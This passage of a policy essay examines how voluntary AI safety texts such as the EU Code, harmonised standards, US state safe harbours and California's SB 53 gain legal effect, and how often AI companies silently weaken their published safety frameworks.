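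For this reason, the AI Office's other new tools may matter as much as its fines. It has opened separate channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. For example, an engineer who knows her employer released a model before the evaluator finished can now tell the regulator directly.

### Harmonised standards and their delay

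A harmonised standard has a stronger legal effect than the Code. A company that follows one is presumed to comply, and an authority that disagrees has to show why it doesn't. The presumption begins only when the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which gives the Commission a final check on the text.

The process is slow. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems in May 2023, according to European Parliament Research. All but one are still in development, and that one took almost three and a half years. In that time, the leading developers have replaced their models several times.

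This delay was one reason lawmakers moved the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027. The case for waiting was reasonable, since a small firm selling CV-sorting software would otherwise have had to guess what the Act's general requirements meant. But job applicants will wait 16 more months for the protection lawmakers had promised them.

Lawmakers could have kept the date and let companies show compliance in other ways, as they did for general-purpose models. The EU Code for those models was about ten weeks late, but the duties still began on time. The comparison is imperfect because the Code addresses a few dozen well-funded providers, while the high-risk rules affect many thousands of companies. Still, it suggests that a law shouldn't depend on a single text that another body may fail to deliver.

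Under the Act, providers of models with systemic risk can rely on codes of practice until a harmonised standard appears. The Commission hasn't asked for one yet, so providers will probably be relying on the Code for years.

### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

A safe harbour legally protects a company that followed a named framework. In their safe harbours, US states have mostly named NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which was not meant to be law.

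The clearest current example is the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (*H.B. No. 149*), in force since January 2026. It bans certain intentional uses of AI, such as systems designed to encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways, including adversarial testing. An internal review also counts if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Without a defence, penalties for a continuing violation run from $2,000 to $40,000 a day.

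This rewards companies for looking for their own mistakes. Without it, a lawyer might advise against testing, because the results could become evidence in court. The phrase "substantially complies" is the weak part, because NIST's texts have no pass mark. A company could point to a folder of policies, and a court would have little to measure them against. A more specific text, such as the profile by Barrett and colleagues, would give the court more to compare them with.

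The Texas Legislature (2025) also overrode local rules on the use of AI systems, so a city that finds the defence too generous can't impose stricter requirements.

Colorado's safe harbour seems to be gone. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) recounts that the state's 2024 AI act required companies to run risk-management programmes, assess the impact of high-risk systems every year and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The act offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation and otherwise followed the NIST framework. xAI sued in April 2026, before the act had taken effect, and the state replaced it in May.

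Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology* describes the new law as a move from risk management to disclosure and consumer rights. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a bank that uses automated technology to refuse a loan will have 30 days to explain in plain language what role the technology played. The applicant can ask the bank to correct inaccurate data and to have a person review the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable. These duties start on 1 January 2027.

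Mills is probably wrong to write that following the NIST framework can still serve as a defence in Colorado. The new law's sections on companies' duties and consumers' rights don't mention NIST, and the heading of its enforcement section mentions a right to cure violations but no defence for following a framework. Mills also describes the old law's risk programmes and impact assessments as part of the new one.

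The change makes sense because following a risk-management framework is a plausible defense for a company accused of managing risk badly, but has little to do with whether the company sent a customer a letter within 30 days. When lawmakers drop a duty, the voluntary text that helped companies meet it loses its legal role.

Colorado's attorney general has offered businesses a less formal assurance that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while they adapt. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a statement doesn't bind anyone. The Chamber wants at least a year between the final rules and the first duties, or a written policy with a chance to correct mistakes. Companies can plan around a statutory defence much better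 than around an official's stated intentions.

### One skipped evaluation under three systems

An invented case shows how much the route matters. A developer with a yearly turnover of €10 billion has signed the White House commitment and the EU Code, and is subject to California's heavier duties. In its published framework, it promises that an outside evaluator will test every new model's hacking ability before release. In February 2027 a rival is about to launch, and the evaluator needs three more weeks to test the developer's most capable model so far. The developer tests the model itself, finds nothing alarming and releases it.

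Under the White House commitment, the developer may not have done anything wrong. It had a safety team, an auditor and internal standards in place on time. The auditor might notice the missing test if its contract covers release decisions, and the board committee might then discuss it. Officials could complain, but the developer would pay no fine, and the public might never hear about the missing test.

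In California, the developer has broken the law by skipping the test, because its framework says that an outsider "will" test the model. With each new model, it must also publish a report stating how far outside evaluators were involved. The attorney general can use an honest report as evidence of the skipped test, and a misleading report can itself be a violation. The penalty for skipping the test is at most $1 million. The developer could have avoided the penalty without running the test by changing its framework the day before the release and publishing its reasons within 30 days.

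The EU case is more complicated because the developer has broken the Code, but the Code is voluntary and the AI Office can fine the developer only for breaking the Act. The developer can't use the Code's exemption for similar models, because this one is clearly more capable than its predecessors. Nor can it use the exemption for providers that fail to find an evaluator, because it had found one. Article 55 of the Act requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art but doesn't mention outside evaluators, so the developer would argue that its own tests were good enough.

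It would have to make this argument without its simplest proof of compliance, much as if it had never signed. The AI Office could demand the test records, run its own evaluation and ask for the model to be restricted until an outsider had tested it. If the Office found a breach of the Act, the fine could reach 3% of €10 billion, or €300 million.

Suppose that waiting three weeks would have cost the developer €15 million in lost sales. In California, even a certain penalty is much cheaper than waiting. In the EU, the chance of a fine that would cancel out the gain is:

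€15 million / €300 million = 5%

A first offence would probably bring a fine well below the maximum. If the developer expects a fine of €30 million, the chance of detection has to be 50% before waiting is cheaper. A small regulator will struggle to make detection that likely unless employees, evaluators or customers tell it what happened. The calculation also leaves out damage to the company's reputation and the risk of having to withdraw the model, either of which could matter more to the company than the fine.

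A developer that had refused to sign the Code would be in a similar position. It would not have to follow the Code's details and would have broken no promise to the EU, but it would still have to convince the AI Office that in-house testing was adequate, and officials would naturally compare its methods with those in the Code.

### The objection that unelected drafters make the law

Critics of giving voluntary texts legal effect argue that it hands lawmaking to unelected people. The European Parliament voted on the AI Act but not on the EU Code, and appointed experts and standards committees decide what the Act's general duties mean in practice. In California, each company writes the text that the attorney general enforces. In Texas, NIST can change the conditions of a legal defence by publishing a new framework.

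The objection goes beyond procedure, because these texts influence how much danger other people have to live with, and those people can't vote the drafters out. The drafters may also be too close to the industry. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that the freedom the AI Act leaves to providers, together with industry's role in setting standards, could weaken the limits on AI agents. The EU's Court of Justice also treats such texts as more than technical advice, having ruled in a 2024 case about toy safety that harmonised standards form part of EU law.

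Defenders reply that public authorities keep control of approval and enforcement. The chairs of the EU Code wrote the text, but it had no legal role until the Commission and the member states accepted it. If they had found it inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules itself. Providers may ignore the Code and prove compliance in another way, and only the Commission can fine them. Defenders also argue that members of parliament can't write test protocols for models that change every few months. Without the experts' text, companies would face a vague duty that officials would interpret case by case, which wouldn't be more democratic.

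The reply is right about formal powers, but in practice authorities have less control than it suggests. The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025, and the duties began on 2 August. If the Commission had rejected the Code, companies would have faced new duties without guidance, so officials had a strong reason to accept a text they might have wanted to improve. Standards bodies gained a similar power because their delay helped to move the start date of the high-risk rules, which nobody had asked them to decide.

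Large companies can also ignore the Code more easily than small ones. A company like Meta can pay lawyers and researchers to make its own case that it complies with the law, but a start-up probably can't, so the voluntary Code is close to compulsory for start-ups.

Enforcement is a safeguard only if the authority is competent and independent. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that overseeing agents takes technical expertise and money that governments struggle to find. An authority that can't judge an evaluation itself has to rely on the drafters' view of what makes a good one. Independence is also a problem. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US Commerce Department's centre for AI standards were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

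The reply doesn't work at all for the White House commitment, which no legislature approved and no authority can enforce. It works only in part in California, because the attorney general can make a company keep its promise but can't reject a promise for being too weak.

Lawmakers can answer much of the objection without writing the technical texts. They can settle the political questions in the law, above all how much harm is acceptable, and leave the methods to experts. They can also let the authority approve a text measure by measure, with published reasons, rather than accept or reject it whole. The authority should also have its own simple rules ready in case the drafters are late. The AI Act already allows the Commission to write "common specifications" when standards bodies don't deliver, but for the high-risk rules, lawmakers postponed the duties instead.

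## Checking whether the text changed law and company conduct

A text can appear in law without having changed anything, because lawmakers or companies might have done the same without it. People who took part in a multi-stakeholder process usually say it made a difference. They may be right, but they would probably say so even if it hadn't.

### Four grades of evidence for influence on law

| Evidence | What it shows | What else could explain it |
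|---|---|---|
| A body's own claim | The body wanted something and the law contains something similar | Others asked for the same thing, or the body mentions only its successes |
| Matching wording | One drafter probably copied from another | Both copied from a third text |
| Lawmakers cite the text | They knew the text and found it useful | They had already decided and wanted support |
| A traced sequence, with rival explanations tested | The text probably changed a particular provision at a particular time | An influence that left no public record |

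The grades are listed from weakest to strongest evidence. For the last grade, a researcher compares dated versions of the law to find provisions that appeared only after the text came out, then checks whether they could have come from an older bill, a foreign law or existing company practice. The researcher also counts the recommendations that were rejected, as researchers do when measuring lobbying on the EU Code.

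### The California working group

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a strict AI safety bill by Senator Scott Wiener. He then asked three experts from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to lead a working group on frontier AI. The group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 submissions, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out in June.

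The participants commented on the text but didn't negotiate it, and the group kept control of it. The group summarised the criticisms without naming the critics and listed the changes it made. These included a stronger case against thresholds based only on training compute and a new discussion of protection for whistleblowers who aren't employees.

Meanwhile, Wiener had a new bill, SB 53. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) describes the February version as largely a whistleblower bill. In July, the month after the working group's report, Wiener added requirements to publish safety practices and report incidents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

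All the weaker kinds of evidence are present for SB 53. In the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the working group's leaders say the law "moves us towards" their principles. The governor's office calls the law "responsive to the recommendations".

Several of the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also repeat the working group's principles almost word for word. The working group had named three key instruments of transparency: whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing. The law's version, however, leaves out third-party evaluations.

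According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but Wiener dropped that requirement to address opposition.

The committee's analysis also quotes the working group on one provision after another. Business groups that criticized the bill cited the group's warning against thresholds based on company size to attack the bill's revenue threshold. Citations from both sides show that the text has authority, but they don't show which provisions it changed. Determining that requires comparing the recommendations with the law and considering other possible sources for each provision.

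| Recommendation | SB 53 as passed | Other possible sources |
|---|---|---|
| Have developers disclose their safety practices | Large developers publish a framework, and a report with each new model | SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the frameworks that companies already published |
| Protect whistleblowers, possibly including contractors | Protects employees who work on safety risks, but not contractors | The February version of the bill |
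| Make developers report incidents and let users report them voluntarily | Developers must report within 15 days; members of the public may report | A New York bill with mandatory incident reporting |
| Support third-party evaluation and protect independent researchers from legal threats | Developers describe how they use outside assessors; no audits and no protection for researchers | Not applicable, as lawmakers mostly left this out |
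| Avoid thresholds based on general company properties | The heavier duties begin at $500 million in yearly revenue | Not applicable, as lawmakers did the opposite |
| Keep thresholds easy to update | A state department recommends new definitions every year | The working group's report is the likeliest source |

The last row shows the clearest link between the working group's suggestions and the law. The group suggested judging a threshold by how early a developer can know that it applies, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. The law requires California's Department of Technology to consider the same three points, in the same order, when it recommends new definitions. That list is unlikely to have come from an older bill about whistleblowers.

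The traced provision is modest, though. It only lets the department advise the legislature, whereas an earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general change who was covered. The working group may have influenced the duties that bind companies, but SB 1047 and existing practice could explain much of the same text.

The working group probably mattered more for the bill's chances than for its wording. In his veto message, Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence and science, and he then commissioned the group's report to provide that evidence. A bill that followed the report would be harder for him to reject. At a hearing recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener said he had incorporated aspects of the report and later amended the bill after intensive work with stakeholders, including the governor's administration.

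Those later changes made the bill considerably less demanding. Besides dropping the audits, Wiener raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Companies' risk assessments of models in internal use became confidential. The working group had accepted that some sensitive information should go only to the government, which lends some support to the confidentiality change. Its position doesn't explain the lower penalty, which more likely resulted from the negotiations.

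### From the Seoul commitments to a legal duty

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 look like an even clearer success, although the timing makes their influence less certain. Twelve developers have published the promised safety frameworks, and rules in the EU and California now require such documents.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects the public versions of all twelve frameworks. Anthropic published its first version in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind on 17 May 2024, a few days before the summit. The commitments can't have caused these three frameworks, though DeepMind may have timed its publication for the summit.

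For the other nine, the dates support the claim. Naver and Magic published frameworks within about six weeks of the Seoul summit. The Seoul deadline was the next AI summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI all published theirs between 3 and 17 February. Seven companies are unlikely to have chosen the same two weeks by chance, so the deadline almost certainly determined when they published, though some might have published a framework eventually without it.

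The next step, from company practice to law, is also well documented. One of SB 53's findings is that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision* says that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", without mentioning Seoul. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many other developers were already doing. The chairs of the EU Code had also built on existing frameworks.

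It is less certain that lawmakers needed the Seoul commitments. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, three months before the summit, and it already contained mandatory safety protocols. He would probably have wanted something similar anyway. But the commitments made it harder for companies to object. By September 2025, a developer that called publishing a framework unworkable would have had to explain why it had already published one. At the hearing, a legislator asked why the large platforms hadn't taken a position on the bill, and Wiener replied that he couldn't speak for them. Trade associations, however, did ask for amendments.

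When lawmakers turn an existing practice into a duty, they also tend to adopt its weaknesses. For example, the companies set their own thresholds under the Seoul commitments, and they still do under both sets of rules.

### A claim of success and a complaint of failure

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, took part in all four working groups for the EU Code and commented on several drafts. After the Code's approval, the Partnership wrote in *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* that the final text reflected most of its recommendations.

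The evidence here is the Partnership's own claim, which is the weakest grade of evidence. The Partnership welcomes the standard form for documenting models, the outside evaluations, the attention to fundamental rights and the monitoring of models after release. It could be right that the Code matches its positions on all of these without having caused any of the matches. The AI Act already required documentation and incident reports, the first draft of the Code already included outside testing, and many civil society groups were campaigning for fundamental rights.

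The Partnership could make its claim of influence over the Code much easier to test by publishing a table of its recommendations, with the date of each and the Code's wording before and after. The table should include the recommendations that failed. For instance, the Partnership still wants legal protection for outside evaluators and more guidance on what companies should make public. If the drafters accepted recommendations that few others had made, that would be better evidence of influence than a high overall share of recommendations accepted.

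At the United Nations, insiders have reported too little influence. At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, 170 countries met with industry and civil society, and an independent scientific panel presented its first assessment of the evidence on AI. Two months later, Paula Bogantes Zamora and Rebecca Finlay, the Dialogue's co-leads for safe, secure and trustworthy AI, wrote that scientists and diplomats still had "no structured way to talk to one another". Bogantes Zamora is Costa Rica's science and technology minister, and Finlay heads the Partnership on AI.

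*We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) proposes a formal channel from the panel into the negotiations before next May. The co-leads also want a common safety baseline built from existing texts, including the OECD principles, the G7 code and the Seoul commitments. They propose a dedicated fund to help poorer governments and civil society groups take part.

Organisers have little reason to understate their event's effect, so their criticism is more credible than praise would be, though they do have an interest in more meetings and more money for the process. Still, the criticism points to a difference between California and the UN. California's governor had asked the working group for advice and could sign a bill, and a senator was ready to put the advice into one, whereas nobody in Geneva had to respond to the panel's findings.

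A formal channel would make the panel's later influence easier to trace if it required negotiators to answer each finding in writing. Without such a rule, the panel could present its next assessment to the negotiators and still have no effect on the text.

### How often companies disclose changes to their promises

After a company publishes a framework, outsiders need to know whether it keeps its commitments and whether it changes them. Zhu studied the second question. If a company weakens a commitment without readers noticing, an auditor who checks its conduct against the current text will find nothing wrong.

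Seven of the twelve developers have published at least two labelled versions of their frameworks. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and coded 710 commitments, including new ones. A change counted as material if it affected the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result. For example, changing "will" to "may" is material, but moving a paragraph isn't.

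Zhu classified each material change as announced, partly announced or silent, based on whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn of it. A change was partly announced if the company mentioned the commitment, or the group of commitments it belonged to, but not what changed or in which direction.

| Developer | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | What the company's account disclosed |
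|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Don't release a high-risk model | Release it if safeguards reduce the risk enough | The change itself, in one line |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold at which AI progress speeds up substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantially faster than "historical rates", with no number | That it had "sharpened" its definitions |
| Microsoft | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | At least every twelve months | That it was "adjusting" the schedule, but not in which direction |
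| OpenAI | Continue to enable outside research and government access | Third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | Nothing |

Zhu calculates the silent revision rate in two ways:

strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes / all material changes

Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account of the revision. They had 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partly announced and 118 silent:

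strict rate = (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

lenient rate = 118 / 392 = 30%

The rates differ because, for about a third of the changes, the company pointed readers to roughly the right part of the document but left them to find the change themselves.

The other four pairs all belong to xAI, which published no account of any revision. Zhu excludes them from both headline rates. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to about 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

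The rates also depend on the unit of counting. If a company rewrites a section with ten commitments and announces only one change, nine changes may count as silent even though a reader of the section has some warning. When Zhu counted by section, and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Anthropic's account of its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0 of its policy, ran to more than 14,000 words, but 67% of the changes were still silent under the strict measure. Companies that listed more separate items tended to have lower rates of silent changes, although eight pairs are too few to be confident about this.

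Only the redline, a copy that marks every edit, disclosed every change. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest. Zhu traced one of these redlines in full and found that it marked all five material changes. The shorter accounts Anthropic published with it omitted two of those changes by the strict measure.

Companies have also replaced files without changing the version number. Meta did this with its first framework in 2025, and the new file narrowed the scope so that it no longer covered models that only matched the frontier.

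### Weaker commitments and less visible changes

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Relocated commitments appear only in another document or as a recommendation. Only eight of the 230 were relocated, so they hardly affect the result.

The 75% figure is the share of changes that weakened a commitment, so it doesn't show how much weaker the frameworks became, or whether they became weaker overall. It leaves out 173 new commitments. If they are included, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. Zhu also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without these mixed cases, the 75% share falls to 70%.

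A count also gives every change the same weight. Anthropic's promise to pause training if it lacked the required safeguards mattered far more than a promise to hold a yearly discussion. To judge a framework's overall direction, someone would have to decide which commitments reduce the most risk, and reasonable people would disagree about that.

Companies were less open about weakenings than strengthenings. On the strict measure, 130 of 187 weakenings were silent (70%), compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%). If all the changes were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that because one person may have written the account of a whole revision, so the changes aren't independent. However, weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight pairs.

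On the lenient measure, the gap almost disappears, at 33% for weakenings and 30% for strengthenings. Companies therefore left out weakenings entirely only slightly more often than strengthenings, but they were more likely to mention weakenings vaguely, as Google DeepMind did when it removed a number and described its definitions as sharper.

Zhu considers two explanations from research on organisations. The first is that the people who write a large company's changelog may not know about every edit. This would explain gaps in general, but not why weakenings are harder to see. The second, that organisations display what looks good and keep quiet about the rest, fits the pattern better. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to deceive. The staff who write the announcement may simply be enthusiastic about the new parts.

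### How reliable the figures are

A Claude model helped with the first round of coding, and Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually and took a small sample of the others. Three new runs of the same model coded everything again. Zhu measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three runs agreed closely on whether a change was material (0.92 to 0.94) and on what had happened to the commitment (0.90 to 0.91). They agreed less on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent (0.76 to 0.80, counting only the rows where this choice arose).

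Zhu then re-examined all 249 rows on which any run had disagreed with the existing codes, and had fresh copies of the model code those rows blind. Two other Claude models also coded a sample of 50 rows. On the three-way choice, their agreement with Zhu's codes was 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that researchers usually require even for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether to code a row as "announced" or "partly announced".

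The re-examination lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore fairly stable under the study's own rules, while the lenient rate depends heavily on how generously one reads a vague sentence in a changelog.

No person other than Zhu coded the changes independently, and Zhu also designed the rules, held the hypothesis and settled the disputes. The other coders were all Claude models, which may share blind spots, and Anthropic, which makes them, is one of the companies studied. Anthropic's two rates, 56% and 67%, don't suggest that the models favoured it, but a human team without a stake in the result should repeat the coding. Zhu has published the documents, rules and codes that such a team would need.

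The study also has no comparison group, so although it shows that readers can't rely on companies' summaries, it doesn't show that AI companies are unusually secretive. Banks and drug companies may disclose changes to their safety policies just as poorly.

### Evidence about what companies do

Even an accurate count of changes to a framework wouldn't show what a company does with its models. A developer may weaken a promise to use outside testers and still use them, or leave the promise unchanged but not use them.

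*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rates twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and comes closest to scoring the Seoul commitments. It assesses the quality of the promises, not whether companies keep them. Each score applies to only one version of a framework, so Zhu suggests that researchers name the version they scored and score again after each revision.

The voluntary commitments that companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 are now mainly of historical interest, but it is still easy to check whether developers publish reports on their models, as the commitments encouraged. The California working group cites the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gave 14 developers an average score of 47% for what they disclosed about risks and 31% for what they disclosed about measures to reduce them. Zhu notes that the index later found transparency declining after an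 initial improvement.

These scores are poor for companies that publicly promised openness, but they are only a rough test of the commitments. The index wasn't designed to measure compliance with them, and the average can hide large differences between companies. The scores also don't show how open the developers would have been without the commitments. A better test would compare the same companies before and after they signed, alongside similar companies that didn't sign, and would require evidence of what each company did.

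Companies' documents show some effects of the law. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework. In it, the company promises to publish and justify changes within 30 days, in almost the same words as the law. The similar wording, together with the document's timing and purpose, leaves little doubt that the promise came from the law.

Microsoft's changelog suggests that a legal minimum can give careful companies a reason to do less, even though it can also raise standards at careless ones. The company said its new twelve-month review schedule was meant to "align with regulatory obligations". The EU Code and the California law both require a review at least once a year, so Microsoft had been promising more than they required.

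The EU Code may also have led xAI to drop a numerical limit from its framework. In the December 2025 version, the company promised to keep its models' dishonesty rate below 50% on a benchmark called MASK. That limit was lax, but anyone could check it. The June 2026 version instead applies "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of security. These terms resemble the Code's, and xAI has signed the Code's safety chapter, so the Code is a likely source of the language.

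### A duty to list every change

The EU Code has a rule similar to California's duty to justify material changes. Signatories must send each update of their framework to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that a company can satisfy either rule with a general explanation that leaves readers unaware of particular changes.

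The available figures show no sign that the California duty has helped so far. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before the duty took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five completed afterwards. These eight revisions are too few, and too different from one another, to show that the law made disclosure worse.

Zhu proposes that companies list each material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. For the OpenAI example, one line would have been enough: "We no longer commit to enabling outside research and government access." A redline would also count, but it needs a supplement because it marks a corrected comma the same way as a deleted promise, and readers may still have to work out whether a change strengthened or weakened the commitment.

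The old versions must stay available too. Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but when Zhu collected the documents, the three earlier versions were no longer on the hosting site. Readers therefore couldn't check the changelog against the earlier texts.

Companies can reasonably reply that frameworks must change as knowledge grows. A test that seemed useful in 2023 may measure the wrong thing in 2026, and a fixed threshold may prove too strict or too loose. Anthropic used a version of this defence when it gave up its promise to pause unilaterally. It wrote that it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments that are difficult but still achievable", and it also set out what it thought the whole industry should do. A modest promise that a company keeps may protect people more than an ambitious one that no company can realistically keep.

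This is a good argument for allowing revisions, including some that weaken a commitment, but it doesn't justify leaving them unlisted. Anthropic openly announced the end of its pause commitment, so people could criticise or defend the decision. The same revision also removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, but Anthropic's account didn't mention this. If there was a good reason for the second change, Anthropic could have explained it in a sentence.

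A listing duty could still give companies' lawyers another reason to prefer vague promises, because every weakened commitment would bring bad headlines. Regulators can limit this by requiring every framework to include specifics, such as measurable thresholds, so that companies can't avoid the duty by having nothing specific to change. Regulators should also accept a weaker commitment when the company explains it well and the evidence supports it, or companies will keep outdated tests to avoid criticism.

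The AI Office already receives every update from the companies that signed the Code's safety chapter, so it could compare the versions without a new rule and ask about any change that the changelog leaves out.

California will soon have more evidence about company conduct. SB 53 requires the state's emergency office to report yearly on serious AI incidents, starting in January 2027, and the attorney general to report on whistleblower disclosures. Both reports will contain only anonymised totals. They may show whether incidents are becoming more common, but the public won't be able to match an incident to a developer and check whether that developer kept its promises.
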